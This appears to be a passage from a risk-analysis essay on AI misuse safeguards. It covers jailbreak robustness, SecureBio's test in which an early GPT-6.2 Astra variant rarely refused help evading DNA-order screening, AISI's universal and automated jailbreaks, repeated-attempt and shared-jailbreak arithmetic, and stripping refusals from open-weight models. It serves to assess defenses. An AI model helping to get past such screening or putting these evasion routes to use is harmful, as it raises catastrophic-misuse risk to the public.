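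OpenAI reports that new training methods made GPT-6 Astra much harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol, even over long interactions. Astra also solved about two and a half times as many FrontierCyber challenges as Sol. If hazard rose in proportion, the leak share would have had to fall by about 60% to keep residual risk the same. OpenAI's safety overview gives no figure for jailbreak robustness, so outsiders can't tell whether it fell that much.

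### Missing refusals and other setbacks

In October 2026, SecureBio tested an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra with OpenAI's biological classifiers switched off, to see whether the model itself would refuse to help people get past the screening of DNA orders. The model refused only 2.1% of the requests, whereas comparable versions of earlier models had refused all of them. In some cases it replaced the dangerous DNA sequence with a harmless one before helping, but SecureBio points out that a user could apply the same help to a dangerous sequence.

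SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated versions a week later. With the classifiers still off, the updated variant refused every request. The versions with full safeguards had refused every request throughout, so testing only the finished product would have missed the fault.

The fault matters because attackers may find a way past the classifiers, and developers sometimes turn them off for trusted customers. Suppose classifiers miss 10% of dangerous requests and the model independently refuses 90% of the ones they miss. Then 1% of dangerous requests get through. If the model refuses only 2.1% of the missed requests, 9.8% get through. This almost tenfold rise in the leak share would increase residual risk as much as the sudden step in the table, with no change in the model's capability.

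A more capable model does not necessarily have better safeguards. AISI compared models' scores on a general science test with how well they resisted attacks in a public competition. The test scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort developers put into them, and that a more capable model could be easier to attack if its safeguards don't improve too.

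By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. Jailbroken systems answered almost as accurately as a similar model with no safeguards. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An attacker with such a tool might need far fewer hours than the experts in the earlier tests, so safeguard improvements measured in hours of human work can disappear quickly.

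### Why effort is not the leak share

The hours an expert needs to defeat a safeguard are easy to measure, but the leak share depends on who wants to cause a catastrophe and how much effort they will make. A safeguard that takes seven hours to defeat might stop nearly all impulsive attackers but hardly any patient, well-organized ones.

If the share of hazard from attackers who would spend more than h hours on a jailbreak is proportional to h^(−a), a 40-fold increase in the effort required cuts the leak share by a factor of 40^a. The cut is 40-fold if a is 1, about sixfold if a is 0.5, and only about 1.4-fold if a is 0.1. For the increase to offset six months of growth in hazard at an elasticity of one, a would have to be at least 0.24. Nobody knows the value of a, but Sandberg and Nelson's model suggests that much of the danger from long, difficult attacks comes from capable groups, for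 whom a would be small.

Attackers can also share a jailbreak. If one person spends 50 hours finding it and a thousand people use it, the average effort is three minutes per person. Anthropic tries to prevent this by paying up to $26,000 for a report of a universal jailbreak, monitoring black markets and fixing the weaknesses it learns about. It expects highly effective universal jailbreaks to be publicly available on at most 10–20% of days.

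That estimate does not imply a leak share of 10% to 20% either. An attacker who needs only a few answers could wait for a day when a jailbreak works, so the leak share for that attack could be much higher. An attacker who needs help over many weeks would lose access each time Anthropic fixed the weakness, so the share could be lower. Anthropic considers the longer attacks more likely and acknowledges that its protection is weaker against the short ones.

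Repeated attempts make block rates similarly hard to interpret. If 1.7% of attacks get through and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has an 82% chance of succeeding at least once. At the older system's rate of 6.9%, the chance would be 99.9%, so the fourfold improvement makes little difference against such a persistent attacker. With only three attempts, the chance is 5% at the newer rate and 19% at the older one, so nearly all the improvement remains. Closing suspicious accounts quickly could therefore help as much as a better classifier, provided attackers can't easily open new ones.

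Anthropic did not try to quantify the remaining risk, writing that the danger of AI-assisted CBRN weapons "cannot be quantified in a way that is grounded in solid real-world statistics". Its stated standard was therefore to put significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm.

Researchers could better estimate the leak share with a trial that gives one group the internet alone, a second group a fully protected model, and a third the same model without safeguards. If, compared with the internet alone, the unprotected model raised success on a harmless stand-in task by 40 percentage points and the protected model raised it by four, the leak share for that task and those people would be 10%. The protected model would have to treat the stand-in task as dangerous, and participants would need time to look for jailbreaks. An internal Anthropic trial of one particular jailbreak suggested that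 even a successful jailbreak may make a model much less helpful.

### Open-weight models

Safeguards on open-weight models are much weaker. Anyone with a model's files can cheaply remove its trained refusals and switch off any separate monitoring, and the developer can't fix weaknesses in copies it no longer controls. The leak share is therefore close to one for anything such a model can do.

Open-weight models limit what safeguards on restricted models can achieve. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking by four to seven months. If so, at an elasticity of one, the best open-weight model has 36% to 55% of the hazard of the best restricted model. Attackers could use it even if the restricted model's safeguards were perfect, so the leak share for AI as a whole could not fall below about a third, far above the 1.7% in the table.

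The size of this floor depends on the elasticity. Open-weight models would pose 60% to 74% of the frontier hazard at an elasticity of 0.5, but only 13% to 31% at an elasticity of 2. Strong safeguards on the best models so prevent a larger share of the hazard if it rises steeply with capability. But they delay the hazard by the same four to seven months either way, and after that it grows as fast as before. A sudden jump at the frontier would also reach everyone within months.

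A shorter delay also raises the floor. At an elasticity of one, the floor rises from 31% to 44% if the delay falls from 8 months, the middle of AISI's range for 2025, to 5.5 months, the middle of its newer range. Total residual risk could therefore grow faster than the frontier hazard even if every restricted model became harder to misuse.

AISI calls the delay an "adaptation buffer", time for defenders to prepare before a capability becomes cheap and widely available. To hold total risk flat, defenders would have to use that time for measures that work whichever model an attacker has, such as fixing software flaws and screening DNA orders.

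Developers can also try to keep an open-weight model from acquiring a dangerous capability by leaving the relevant material out of its training data. In October 2026, AISI reported that this was effective and selective for open-weight protein models, but would not necessarily survive fine-tuning, which is further training on new data. Limits on access to a tool can also be bypassed, because someone with an agent that can rebuild the tool from a published paper, as GPT-6.2 Astra did on ReproBAIT, may not need the original.

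### If capability grows faster

AISI's estimate of a 4.7-month doubling time may already be out of date. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found capabilities advancing roughly twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. The next table applies those multiples to the 4.7-month doubling time, at an elasticity of one and again starting from a leak share of 10%.

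| Pace of progress | Doubling time | Growth in hazard per year | Leak share allowed after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| As estimated in February | 4.7 months | 5.9× | 1.7% |
| 1.3 times as fast | 3.6 months | 10× | 1.0% |
| Twice as fast | 2.4 months | 34× | 0.29% |
| Three times as fast | 1.6 months | 202× | 0.05% |

The required rate is the pace multiplied by the elasticity, so doubling either one doubles it. The table's figures may be somewhat too high, because AISI's data run into early 2026 and could already include part of the acceleration.

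OpenAI's data on pretraining suggest a much larger change. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly the model predicts. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed newly released OpenAI figures for 13 of the company's models. They found that loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, 7.1 times as fast.

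If time horizons also grew seven times as fast, hazard would rise about 240,000-fold in a year at an elasticity of one, and no safeguard could improve that fast. But loss is a poor guide to how fast time horizons grow. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later training stage that teaches models to solve problems. If those scores are from the Epoch Capabilities Index, the difference corresponds to about a 21-fold increase in time horizon, at five points per doubling.

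Loss can also mislead in the other direction, by understating gains in capability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Someone who measured capability by loss and assumed an elasticity of one would have concluded that safeguards hardly needed to improve, even though models were learning to complete far longer tasks.

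The broader capability indexes have not shown an acceleration like the one in OpenAI's loss. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, and that using them better can raise test scores without changing loss. Techkoll also reports that estimates of the acceleration range from four to ten times, depending on how METR fits the trend, and that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's.

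The fall may also be a one-time catch-up. gw (2026) argues in an online forum post, *gw's Shortform*, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of research at once. Mowshowitz also mentions Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artifact of how OpenAI measured it, but doubts it.

Safeguards would have to improve much more under a lasting acceleration than under a one-time catch-up. At an elasticity of one, a catch-up of two extra doublings in the time horizon would require safeguards to cut the leak share by an additional factor of four, once. If the pace of progress doubled for good, they would have to cut it by an additional factor of 5.9 every year. OpenAI's data cover only about nine months since the break, too short a time to tell which is happening.

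Developers could also hold risk flat by slowing capability growth to a pace that safeguards can match. If they could halve the leak share every year, time horizons could double every year at an elasticity of one, or every two years at an elasticity of two. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes loss as a basis for shared safety standards. Developers would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and would cross each one only after they had become better at understanding and monitoring their models.

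In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes shared measures on Anthropic's behalf but objects that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. Lorica, summarizing Anthropic's argument, adds that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. A limit on loss alone would have allowed the entire gain from GPT-4o to o3.
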